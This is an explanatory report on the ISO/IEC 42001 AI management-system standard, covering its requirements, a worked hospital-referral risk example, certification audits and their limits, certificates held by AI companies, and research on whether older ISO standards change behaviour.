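An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to run an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records it uses to govern its AI. ISO (2023) describes the document as the world's first standard for such systems. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, from a clinic with one chatbot to a company that trains the largest models. The 51-page document costs 225 Swiss francs. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

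Clauses 1 to 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. None of the requirements limits a model's error rate, its size or the computation used to train it. ISO uses the same headings for clauses 4 to 10 in ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, so a company that already follows one of those can add AI to its existing audits and management meetings.

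### The seven clauses

Clause 4, on context, requires the organisation to work out which laws, contracts and internal matters affect its AI, and whether it acts as a developer, supplier, customer or several of these. The organisation must identify who has an interest in its AI, such as patients and regulators, and decide which of their requirements the management system will address. It must also determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. It then documents the scope of the management system, which may cover only part of a company. For example, a software firm could include its medical product and leave out its marketing chatbot.

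Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. Top management must also make someone responsible for keeping the system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance.

Clause 6, on planning, requires the organisation to assess the risks and impacts of its AI. The organisation must also set objectives for its AI, measurable if practicable, and decide who will do what by when. Clause 7, on support, requires it to provide resources, keep evidence that its people are competent, and control its documents so that nobody works from an old version.

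Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans and to repeat its assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. The organisation also has to control the relevant products and services it gets from outside, which would include a language model licensed from another company.

Clause 9 requires the organisation to decide what to measure and how, audit itself, and present the results to top management. Clause 10 requires it to deal with nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, and look for their causes. ISO calls the overall approach Plan-Do-Check-Act. Clauses 4 to 7 roughly cover Plan, while clauses 8, 9 and 10 cover Do, Check and Act respectively.

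### How the assessments fit together

Clause 6 requires an AI system impact assessment and an AI risk assessment, which are easy to confuse. The impact assessment covers what a system could do to individuals, groups and societies. The risk assessment covers those consequences and also the consequences for the organisation itself, such as a lawsuit or a lost contract. The organisation has to consider the impact assessment when it carries out the risk assessment, which makes it harder to overlook harms to others that have no consequences for the organisation.

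The steps lead from a possible harm to a control, the standard's term for a measure that maintains or changes a risk:

1. The organisation sets risk criteria, its own rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It assesses the impact of the system's deployment, its intended use and its foreseeable misuse.
3. It works out the consequences of each risk and, where it can, a realistic likelihood. It compares the result with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.
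4. It chooses how to treat those risks and which controls it needs, then compares its choice with the list in Annex A to make sure that it has not missed a necessary one.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls.
6. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains.

Annex A has 38 reference controls in nine areas.

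| Area | Controls | What one of them involves |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Reviewing the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Giving people a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documenting the data a system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assessing possible effects on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Setting criteria for testing a system |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Recording where data came from |
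| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Letting outsiders report harm |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keeping to a system's intended use |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | Dividing responsibilities between companies |

An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in the statement of applicability. It can argue that its risk assessment showed no need for the control, or that no law or contract requires it. For example, a hospital that buys a finished system could leave out A.6.2.3, on documenting a system's design, because it did not design the system. An organisation can also add its own controls.

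Excluding a control does not always remove the requirement, because clauses 4 to 10 apply in any case. An organisation that excluded A.5.2, which calls for an impact assessment process, would still need that process under clause 6.1.4. Exclusion has more effect for controls with no counterpart in the clauses, such as the one on computing resources.

Annex B gives guidance on each of the 38 controls. Its title page labels it "normative", ISO's usual term for binding text, but the guidance is worded with "should" and "can". An organisation must consider the guidance when putting controls in place, but does not have to justify departing from it in the statement of applicability.

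### One risk at a referral firm

Suppose a firm adapts a language model to sort the referral letters that family doctors send to a hospital. The tool marks each letter "urgent" or "routine". The hospital receives 50,000 letters a year, of which 1,000 are urgent. If the tool marks an urgent letter as routine, a patient with a possible cancer may wait months for an appointment.

Under the firm's risk criteria, the tool may miss at most 1% of urgent letters, or 10 a year. In a test on 500 letters that hospital doctors had already judged urgent, it misses 20. At that 4% rate it would miss 40 patients a year, so the risk is unacceptable and the firm has to treat the risk.

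The impact assessment shows that the tool missed a larger share of test letters when the patient had spoken to the doctor through an interpreter, a difference that the average doesn't show. It missed 9 of these 75 letters (12%), compared with 11 of the other 425 (2.6%). The guidance in Annex B suggests looking at fairness and at the needs of particular groups, which gives the firm a reason to break down its results this way.

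The firm chooses two treatments. It adjusts the tool to mark doubtful letters as urgent, although hospital doctors then have to read about 2,000 more letters a year. It also agrees with the hospital that a nurse will read every letter that the tool marks routine and that mentions an interpreter. In a second test, on 500 new urgent letters, the tool misses 8, and 5 of those mention an interpreter. If the nurse catches all 5, the remaining 3 are 0.6% of urgent letters, or 6 patients a year. The firm's managers accept that risk.

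With so few misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%, so the rate could still be above the firm's limit. The standard does not set a sample size, but it requires an assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". An auditor could cite that phrase and ask why the firm thought 500 letters were enough.

The firm's statement of applicability includes A.6.2.4, on testing, because the firm needs a pass mark before release, and A.10.2, on dividing responsibilities, because the nurse works for the hospital. A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 cover monitoring and event logs. Annex A has no specific control for a second reader, so the firm adds the nurse's check as its own control.

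Once the tool is in use, the hospital tells the firm whenever a doctor finds that a patient marked "routine" should have been marked "urgent". About 250 urgent letters arrive each quarter, so the firm expects one or two misses. Under its written procedure, an engineer must investigate if the count reaches four.

In the third quarter the count is seven, or 2.8%. Family doctors in the area have started using a new referral form with the symptoms in a table, which the tool reads badly. The model has not changed. Annex B recommends monitoring partly because the data a system receives can drift away from its training data.

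Nobody investigates. Two months later, an internal auditor discovers this when she compares the quarterly counts with the engineers' records. She can be an employee or an outsider working for the firm, but the firm has to choose auditors who can be objective and impartial, so she should not be the person who runs the monitoring. She finds that the alert went to the mailbox of an engineer who had left. The firm has broken its own procedure, which counts as a nonconformity even though ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify where alerts should go.

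Clause 10.2 then requires the firm to deal with the consequences and the cause, as well as forwarding the alert to someone else. The firm tells the hospital, whose staff re-read every letter that the tool has marked routine since the new form arrived. It finds that the fault arose because it had tied the alert to a person instead of a post, then searches for similar cases and finds two other alerts with the same fault. It redirects all three, retrains the tool on the new form, and asks the hospital to warn it of future changes. A quarter later it checks that the alerts work and that the count has fallen. It keeps records of the problem, the actions and the results.

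In this example, the management system gave the firm a written limit, a count to compare with it, and a person responsible for noticing that nobody had acted. It did not prevent the failure or catch it quickly.

### A second firm with looser criteria

A competitor sells a tool that also misses 4% of urgent letters, but the competitor's risk criteria allow 5%, or 50 patients a year at the same hospital. The competitor carries out an impact assessment, compares the risk with its criteria and finds it acceptable, so it adds no nurse and does not adjust the tool. Its managers sign the plan, and it monitors the tool, audits itself and corrects any breaches of its procedures.

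Both firms can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, although one expects to miss 6 urgent patients a year and the other 40, because clause 6.1.1 requires each firm to have risk criteria but lets it choose them.

The competitor's policy must still commit it to meeting the requirements that apply to it, so it could not ignore a stricter limit in a medical-device law or in its contract with the hospital. It must also assess the consequences for patients and document the result, so its managers could not easily say later that they had not known about them. ISO and IEC suggest in the guidance that organisations base acceptable values on expert advice and on how well people do the same job without AI. If the hospital's clerks used to miss 2% of urgent letters, a limit of 5% would be hard to defend.

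An auditor could ask the competitor how it arrived at 5%, and could object if it had never considered the guidance or had left patients out of its assessment. But the auditor could not fail the competitor for choosing 5%, because no clause sets a figure. The standard requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", but does not require the same for risk criteria, so a hospital comparing the two firms would have to ask for them.

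The case for this freedom is much the same as NIST's case for leaving risk tolerance open. The drawback is that customers may take conformity to mean that two products are equally safe.

### What to document about computing resources

Control A.4.5 is the closest ISO/IEC 42001 comes to compute reporting. It requires an organisation to "document information about the system and computing resources utilized for the AI system". The standard does not require a total number of operations and does not name FLOP or any other unit of compute.

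Under Annex B, the record "can include" the resources that the system needs, for instance to show that it will run on a small device. It can also include where the computers are (on the organisation's premises or in a cloud), their processing, network and storage capacity, and the effect of the hardware, including its environmental impact and cost. The organisation should also consider that development and operation may need different resources. Annex B's list has no entry for how long a training run lasted.

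The referral firm adapted its model by training it further on eight rented NVIDIA H100 chips. It could keep either of these records:

| | Brief record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Rented cloud GPUs | Eight H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
| Location | Germany | Germany |
| Storage | 2 terabytes | 2 terabytes |
| Training time | Not stated | 10 hours |
| Model FLOP utilisation | Not stated | 34% |
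| Compute for the adaptation | Impossible to calculate | About 9.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

An auditor would probably accept both records, since both describe computing resources, but only the fuller one would help the firm with European law. The European Commission would treat the firm as the provider of the modified model if the adaptation used more compute than a threshold, which is at its lowest a third of 10²³ FLOP. The fuller record shows that the adaptation used about 0.3% of that amount. A firm with only the brief record would have to reconstruct its computing hours from old bills.

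It is also unclear whether the record should include the computation another company used to train the original model, which was vastly more than the referral firm used. Annex B mentions that third parties can provide resources, so A.4.5 could be read as covering that training too. But the referral firm may have no way of finding out how much computation the training took, and the guidance on suppliers calls only for "appropriate and adequate documentation" from them.

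An organisation can also leave out A.4.5 if it justifies doing so. Clause 7.1 does require resources, but only those for running the management system, such as staff and training. A company that develops very large models would struggle to argue that its computers are irrelevant to its risks, but a small firm that uses a chatbot over the internet might succeed.

A company could set a stricter rule in its own procedures, such as requiring engineers to calculate the model FLOP of every training run and record the number format, the hours and the method. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits to check the organisation's own requirements as well as those of the standard, so a missing figure would be a nonconformity. Two companies with such rules could still count differently, because each would choose its own method.

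### Companion documents

Three other documents add detail that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out. ISO/IEC 22989, published in July 2022, defines terms and describes basic concepts, including the roles of organisations and the stages of an AI system's life cycle. It is ISO/IEC 42001's only normative reference, so its definitions affect what the requirements mean. For example, a dispute over whether a product counts as an "AI system" would start with the definition in ISO/IEC 22989. The vocabulary is still changing. According to *Information technology*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, DIN, work on a second amendment began on 26 October 2025.

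The AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that helps organisations build risk management into their AI activities and that each can adapt to its own situation. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the referral firm to have a risk assessment process, and the firm could use ISO/IEC 23894 to help design one. A firm that already had a good method could ignore ISO/IEC 23894 and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

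ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, came out in May 2025, seventeen months after ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes it as guidance on identifying, evaluating and documenting how a system and its foreseeable applications may affect people and society. A table hosted by NIST (2025) compares a draft of ISO/IEC 42005 with the AI RMF, and shows that the draft has separate headings for allocating responsibilities, recording and reporting results, approving them, and monitoring them afterwards. Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers impact assessment in a few sentences, and Annex B gives more guidance.

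A fourth document, ISO/IEC 42006, is for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, so the referral firm would not need to apply it.

### Comparison with the AI RMF

ISO/IEC 42001 refers to the AI RMF in a note, for its account of roles in the life cycle of an AI system. NIST also hosts a crosswalk, supplied by Microsoft, that lists the matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 for each of the framework's subcategories. On its *Crosswalk Documents* page, NIST warns that including a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other.

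| AI RMF subcategory | Matching parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Govern 1.6, inventory of AI systems | B.4.2 to B.4.6, documenting resources |
| Map 1.5, risk tolerance | Clause 6.1.1, risk criteria |
| Measure 1.3, independent or internal assessors | Clauses 6.1.2 and 9.2.2, and guidance on impact assessment |
| Measure 2.12, environmental impact | B.4.5, computing resources, and B.5.5, effects on society |
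| Manage 2.3, responding to unknown risks | Clauses 6.1.1 to 6.1.3 and 10.2 |

The two documents overlap substantially. The referral firm's 1% limit would serve as its risk tolerance under Map 1.5, and its test results would be evidence for several subcategories under Measure. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves an organisation as much discretion over environmental impact as Measure 2.12 does, since the environment is only one example of an effect on society that the organisation might assess.

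The crosswalk can match provisions that require different things. It matches Map 1.2, which calls for teams that reflect demographic diversity, with clause 7.2 and B.4.6. Clause 7.2 requires competent staff and does not mention diversity. B.4.6 mentions demographic groups only as something an organisation "can include" where the design of the system makes it necessary. An organisation could meet clause 7.2 in full without achieving Map 1.2.

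Many of the matches are with Annex B, which an organisation only has to consider, so they show that the subjects overlap but not that the standard imposes a duty. The crosswalk also contains slips, such as labelling B.2.2 "Customers" in one row when it is about the AI policy. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). The draft and the published text number their clauses and controls the same way, so the crosswalk's references also apply to the published text.

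The largest practical difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation leave out less. A company following the AI RMF can start with ten subcategories and postpone the rest. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it can leave out controls if it justifies doing so, but it must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10, including internal audits and reviews by top management. It must also explain its omissions in a statement of applicability, which has no equivalent in the AI RMF.

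### Whether a revision has begun

ISO and IEC do not appear to have started revising ISO/IEC 42001. In June 2026, ISO still listed the first edition as current, with no amendment. SC 42's business plan from September 2025 includes only an "assessment of possible revision of existing body of work" by its working group on foundational standards, over about three years.

Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) lists a version dated 18 March 2026, which is the European adoption of the 2023 text. ISO/IEC 42003 will give guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001, including the skills people need to run AI management systems. The project began in March 2025, according to DIN, and ISO still listed it at an early stage in June 2026. As guidance, it will not add requirements, though it may influence how organisations and auditors interpret the existing ones.

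## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establish?

To show others that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can pay a certification body to audit its AI management system. If the system meets the standard, the organisation receives a certificate that lasts three years. The certificate covers the management system within a stated scope, not the AI products. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets rules for these certification bodies, requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

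### From application to certificate

The organisation first proposes a scope. According to *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, by Manimbo and Sigman (2026) of the American certification body Schellman, the scope gives the organisation's role, the function its AI supports, and the names of the AI systems covered. The scope can be narrow. A single department can apply, according to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group. Even a new company that is not yet fully operational may be able to apply if it can show that its policies and procedures exist.

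The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the organisation's documents, including its policies, its methods for assessing risks and impacts, and its statement of applicability. This takes one or two days, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), another Schellman article. The auditors report any areas of concern, and the organisation usually has 4 to 12 weeks to deal with them before stage 2. If more than six months pass between the stages, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

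In stage 2, which takes from three days to nine or more, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. At the referral firm in the earlier example, they would already have read the procedure for investigating missed urgent letters, and might now ask an engineer for the last four quarterly counts, the alerts that followed and the notes of each investigation. They would also look at the firm's internal audits and its managers' reviews.

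ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, classifies nonconformities as major or minor. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results. A firm's failure to ever audit itself would probably be major, while one missing signature would be minor. Several minor failures to meet the same requirement can add up to a major one. The certification body must verify that the firm has corrected every major nonconformity before it issues a certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the firm's plan to correct it.

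The auditors recommend a result, but somebody who took no part in the audit has to make the decision.

### The next three years

The auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and do a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. According to Tamura, a surveillance audit takes two to five days or more. On those figures, auditors spend roughly 8 to 21 days with a company in a three-year cycle, though a large company may need more.

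Auditors check every control in the scope during the initial audit, but often only some during a surveillance audit. For each control they check, they look at a sample of the records. Suppose the referral firm has records of 200 changes to its tool, and 10 lack the approval that its procedure requires. An auditor who picks 10 records at random has a 59% chance of seeing none of the faulty ones. If 100 lacked approval, that chance would be less than 0.1%. Auditors often choose records by judgement instead of at random, so the real odds vary, but such an audit is much better at catching widespread neglect than occasional lapses. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the auditors to warn the client at the closing meeting that they saw only a sample.

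Companies sometimes describe a surveillance audit as a full recertification. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, was "recertified" in 2026, a year after its first certificate in March 2025. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* calls this a surveillance audit, which fits the three-year certification cycle better.

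### Who may carry out the audit

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to auditors of factories and hospitals as well as to auditors of AI companies. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements about AI. Under ISO's rules, each auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to a university degree;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
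- 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years.

Every auditor must know about AI, but team members can divide the more specialised knowledge among themselves. A team auditing the referral firm would need people who understand language models and people who understand how hospitals work. Together they must be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed someone back to the part of the management system that failed.

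One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement for someone who audits a company that trains the largest models. It is probably enough to judge whether the company followed its own testing procedure, but few people with that experience could judge whether the tests would reveal a dangerous ability. The requirements for team leaders are also looser until the end of 2027, because experience of three information-security audits can replace experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

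ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on audit time, so a certification body cannot win clients simply by offering the shortest audit. The AIQI Consortium lists the size, complexity and maturity of the management system among the factors that affect the number of audit days.

Accreditation bodies use both standards to assess certification bodies. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has finished its pilot programme and is still taking applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ANAB, its American counterpart, also runs a programme. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had become the first certification body to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, UKAS and RvA, the Dutch accreditation body.

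ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors, in July 2025. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot all received their first certificates before then, so their initial auditors did not have to meet the requirements in the standard's final text.

### Certificates held by AI companies

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year. Schellman, which is accredited by ANAB, issued it for "our AI management system". The announcement mentions policies, testing, transparency and oversight, but does not name the products or activities in the scope. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work, lists the certificate and directs users of consumer plans to a separate article. This suggests, but does not prove, that the scope excludes the consumer plans. The certificate also appears in a public registry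 run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the certificate's date and describes the standard, but does not give the scope. Anyone who wants to know whether the audit covered the training of new models has to get the certificate from Anthropic's Trust Center and read its scope.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was more specific when it announced its certificate in November 2024. It named four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies; Q Business, an assistant for office workers; Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The list did not include Rekognition, the AWS service for analysing images and faces. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* lists the ANAB-accredited firm Schellman as the certifier and refers readers to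 the certificate for the current list of services.

AWS's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Amazon Bedrock covers how AWS manages the service, including how it deals with suppliers. Bedrock offers Anthropic's Claude, but AWS's auditors did not audit how Anthropic trained it. AWS also tells its customers that its certificate does not make them certified.

Microsoft has had its products certified separately, with one certificate covering Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. In July 2025 it announced certification for Azure AI Foundry Models, a collection of AI models for developers, and for Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. Collab365 points out that the Copilot certificate does not cover how a customer sets up the product. For example, if a company has given every employee access to the salary files, Copilot may quote them to any employee who asks, and the certificate is no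 evidence that it won't.

A-LIGN (2025), the certification body for the software company Automation Anywhere, for example, listed the certificate's scope as "All AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions delivered to AAI customers". The certificate also mentions the company's own models, its AI agents, and language models that it obtains through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The scope is broad, but it refers to what is delivered to customers, so an AI system that the company used to screen its own job applicants would appear to be outside it.

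Surveillance audits of AWS in November 2025 and Microsoft 365 Copilot in March 2026 found no nonconformities. A clean result could mean that the company runs its system well or that the auditors were lenient, and readers cannot tell which from the certificate alone. The audit report is more useful because it should describe what the auditors examined. Microsoft makes its Copilot report available on its Service Trust Portal.

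### How many certificates there are

The best source for a worldwide figure is the ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates from accredited certification bodies. The 2025 edition is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from the international association of accreditation bodies, reports more than 3.28 million certificates valid at the end of 2025 across all the standards in the survey. Of these, 1,611,729 were for ISO 9001 (quality), 739,390 for ISO 14001 (environmental management), and 599,532 for ISO 45001 (workplace safety). That leaves about 330,000 for all the other standards combined, and ISO/IEC 42001 probably accounts for only a small part of them.

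Companies' own claims about how many organisations are certified are a poor substitute for an independent count. In an October 2026 press release, *Among the Giants* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group said it was one of fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide, but gave no source. Even honest counts can differ, because some people count organisations and others count certificates. Microsoft is one organisation with several certified products, and one certificate can cover many sites. Some counts may also include unaccredited certificates, which the ISO Survey leaves out.

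A count of certificates can also go out of date quickly. ISO published ISO 45001 in 2018, and IAF's *2020 ISO Survey results published* (2021) reported that the number of certificates for it rose by 392% between 2019 and 2020. If ISO/IEC 42001 is growing at a similar rate, a figure for December 2025 may be several times too low a year later.

### What the auditors can confirm

Aventra Group also claimed that its certificate would let customers "entirely bypass" months of checks on their supplier. A customer who skipped those checks would be relying on the certificate for things that the auditors never tested. The referral firm again makes a useful example:

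| Subject | What the auditors can confirm | What they do not test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | The firm has a limit of 1% for missed urgent letters and applies it | Whether 1% is strict enough |
| Testing | The firm tested its tool on 500 letters and kept the results | How the tool performs on other letters |
| Monitoring | Engineers investigated the alerts in the sample | What happened to other alerts |
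| Misuse | The firm considered how people might misuse its model | What the model could do for a determined attacker |
| Training compute | The firm has the record that its own procedure requires | Whether the figure is true |

The left-hand findings have some value, because managers who know an auditor will ask for evidence every year have a reason to keep records and follow up problems. But the competitor with a limit of 5% could hold the same certificate as the referral firm.

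Suppose a developer's procedure requires its engineers to calculate the training compute of every model. An engineer records 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and calculates 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The auditors can find the record, confirm that the engineer used the approved formula and check the multiplication. If the run actually used 20 trillion tokens, the correct total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the record would still look complete. To find the mistake, the auditors would have to compare the record with the training logs. ISO/IEC 42001 allows this but does not require it, and the auditors have only a few days to audit the entire management system.

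The developer may also withhold some material from the auditors. Before an audit, the certification body must ask whether the developer has any confidential information, such as source code or raw data, that it cannot show. If the certification body decides that it can audit the management system adequately without this material, the audit goes ahead. Otherwise, the audit has to wait until the developer arranges access. This rule is reasonable for an audit of management processes, which an auditor can usually judge from minutes, logs and interviews. But a regulator checking a compute figure would need the material that the developer is most likely to withhold.

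### Who pays the auditors

The audited company chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to another next time if it dislikes the findings. ISO and IEC try to limit how much this affects the auditors' judgement, mainly by forbidding other business between the company and the certification body.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections", or outsource the certification work. It can teach public courses if the content is generic, and it can tell a client what it could improve as long as it doesn't recommend a specific solution. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to look for threats to their impartiality, including financial ones. Someone who has advised a client must normally wait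 two years before auditing it.

Tamura recommends an optional "readiness assessment" before the audit, to find gaps that the organisation can then close. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body may check whether a client is ready, but it must not give recommendations or use the check to justify a shorter audit. In practice, it may be hard to describe a gap clearly without hinting at how to close it.

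The rules also don't address the fee, and one client can pay several. In 2023 Schellman audited Microsoft's cloud services under a standard for managing IT services. Schellman's *Microsoft Azure, Dynamics and Online Services ISO 20000-1 Recertification Report* (2023) lists four other reviews that it performed for the same services, covering information security, quality, business continuity and cloud security. This is ordinary practice and saves the client time, since one team can ask about staff training once instead of five times. But the certification body could lose five contracts in a dispute over one certificate.

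A certification body also has reasons to be strict. It could lose many clients at once if it lost its accreditation, and its certificates would be worth little if customers stopped trusting them. But the accreditation body observes only some audits, so it may never learn of a lenient one. Most research on how such incentives affect auditors covers older industries.

### Evaluators inside the companies

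AI developers have recently begun to admit another kind of outsider, independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

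OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

With this access, evaluators can examine what certification auditors usually take on trust. For example, a developer's policy might require it to withhold a model that could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. A certification auditor would check that the developer had run its test and that the right manager had signed the result. An embedded evaluator could try the attack with the model, ask the engineers whether the test was too easy, and report it if the manager had made a poor decision. The public would also learn more from a published report than from a certificate, which gives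 only the final result.

Embedded evaluation has weaknesses that certification does not. The evaluators depend on the developer's continued consent, and their terms differ between companies. No standard sets out what they must examine or how experienced they must be, and no accreditation body checks their work. Favourable reports on different companies are therefore hard to compare. Six American companies have agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors, who could work either as certifiers or as embedded evaluators.

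Embedded evaluation also needs scarce experts, so it will probably remain limited to a few developers of the most capable models. A hospital choosing between the two referral tools cannot expect METR to examine them, but it can ask each firm for its certificate, statement of applicability, risk criteria and latest audit report.

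## Have older management-system standards changed how organisations behave?

There appears to be no published study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF has made AI systems safer or organisations more careful. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) found very little work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and described the literature on emerging technologies such as AI as "even more scarce or nonexistent".

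Researchers know more about the older standards ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO 14001 (environmental management) than about ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors certify organisations against all three in much the same way.

### Separating selection from effect

Firms choose whether to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms can mislead. Suppose careful firms have 2 serious incidents a year, careless firms have 6, and certification doesn't change either number. If 80% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of uncertified firms are, certified firms will average 2.8 incidents a year and uncertified firms 4.8, entirely because careful firms are more likely to get certified.

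Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *Does Ecocertification in Developing Countries Boost Compliance?* uses data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to obtain ISO 14001 certificates, perhaps because they had a reputation to repair. The researchers therefore compared certified plants with similar uncertified ones. Regulators later fined both groups equally often, so certification did not seem to improve compliance.

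### Evidence on ISO 14001

American data gave a more favourable result. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. Regulators listed the average facility as breaking air-pollution rules for 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001, or about 2.7 months out of 24. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification cut this by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.4 months, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

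To account for selection, they first estimated how likely each facility was to seek a certificate, given its size, past compliance, inspections and other features. They then adjusted the comparison for that likelihood. The calculation assumes that a facility's emissions in the mid-1990s affected its later compliance only by influencing whether it sought a certificate. They argue that this is reasonable because American rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping, not quantities of pollution. But the assumption would fail if large emitters also hired more compliance staff. The result was similar without it, though the estimate then depended on an assumption about how unmeasured influences were distributed.

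A facility can follow the rules more closely without polluting less. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) looked directly at emissions from over 3,000 facilities and found that certified facilities reduced them more than uncertified ones did. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) compared countries from 1991 to 2005. A 1% rise in the number of ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a fall of about 0.064% in sulphur dioxide emissions, but they found no significant link with water pollution. They had expected a weaker result for water because firms, regulators and campaigners give less attention to pollution that is hard to see.

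Other results vary with the type of firm. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) studied American makers of transport equipment. They concluded that encouraging certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that reducing off-site pollution, or pollution from small firms, might require other incentives or regulation. An earlier version of the paper lists four previous studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance.

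Another way to avoid self-selection is to study laws that require every plant to plan, because plants cannot opt in or out. In the 1990s, 14 American states made manufacturers review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compares changes at about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws, and reports a measurable improvement in environmental performance. This is some of the best evidence that planning itself can help. However, the states chose whether to pass the laws, the plants reported their own chemical releases, and a legal duty may change behaviour more than a voluntary certificate does.

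### Quality standards and workplaces

ISO 9001 is closer in subject to ISO/IEC 42001, since both cover how a firm makes and checks its products. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and payroll also grew faster.

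Levine and Toffel matched companies by propensity score, an estimate of how likely each one was to adopt the standard given its recorded characteristics. Matching removes recorded differences, such as size, but not unrecorded ones, such as an ambitious new manager or a large order the company expects to win. Such an order could lead a company both to seek a certificate and to grow. Even if ISO 9001 caused all of the growth, higher sales would not show that the products had become better or safer.

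### Certificates without practice

Some firms get certified mainly for appearances. Research published in 2011 measured how thoroughly facilities certified to ISO 14001 had implemented the standard. Those that had implemented it well had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. Certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones.

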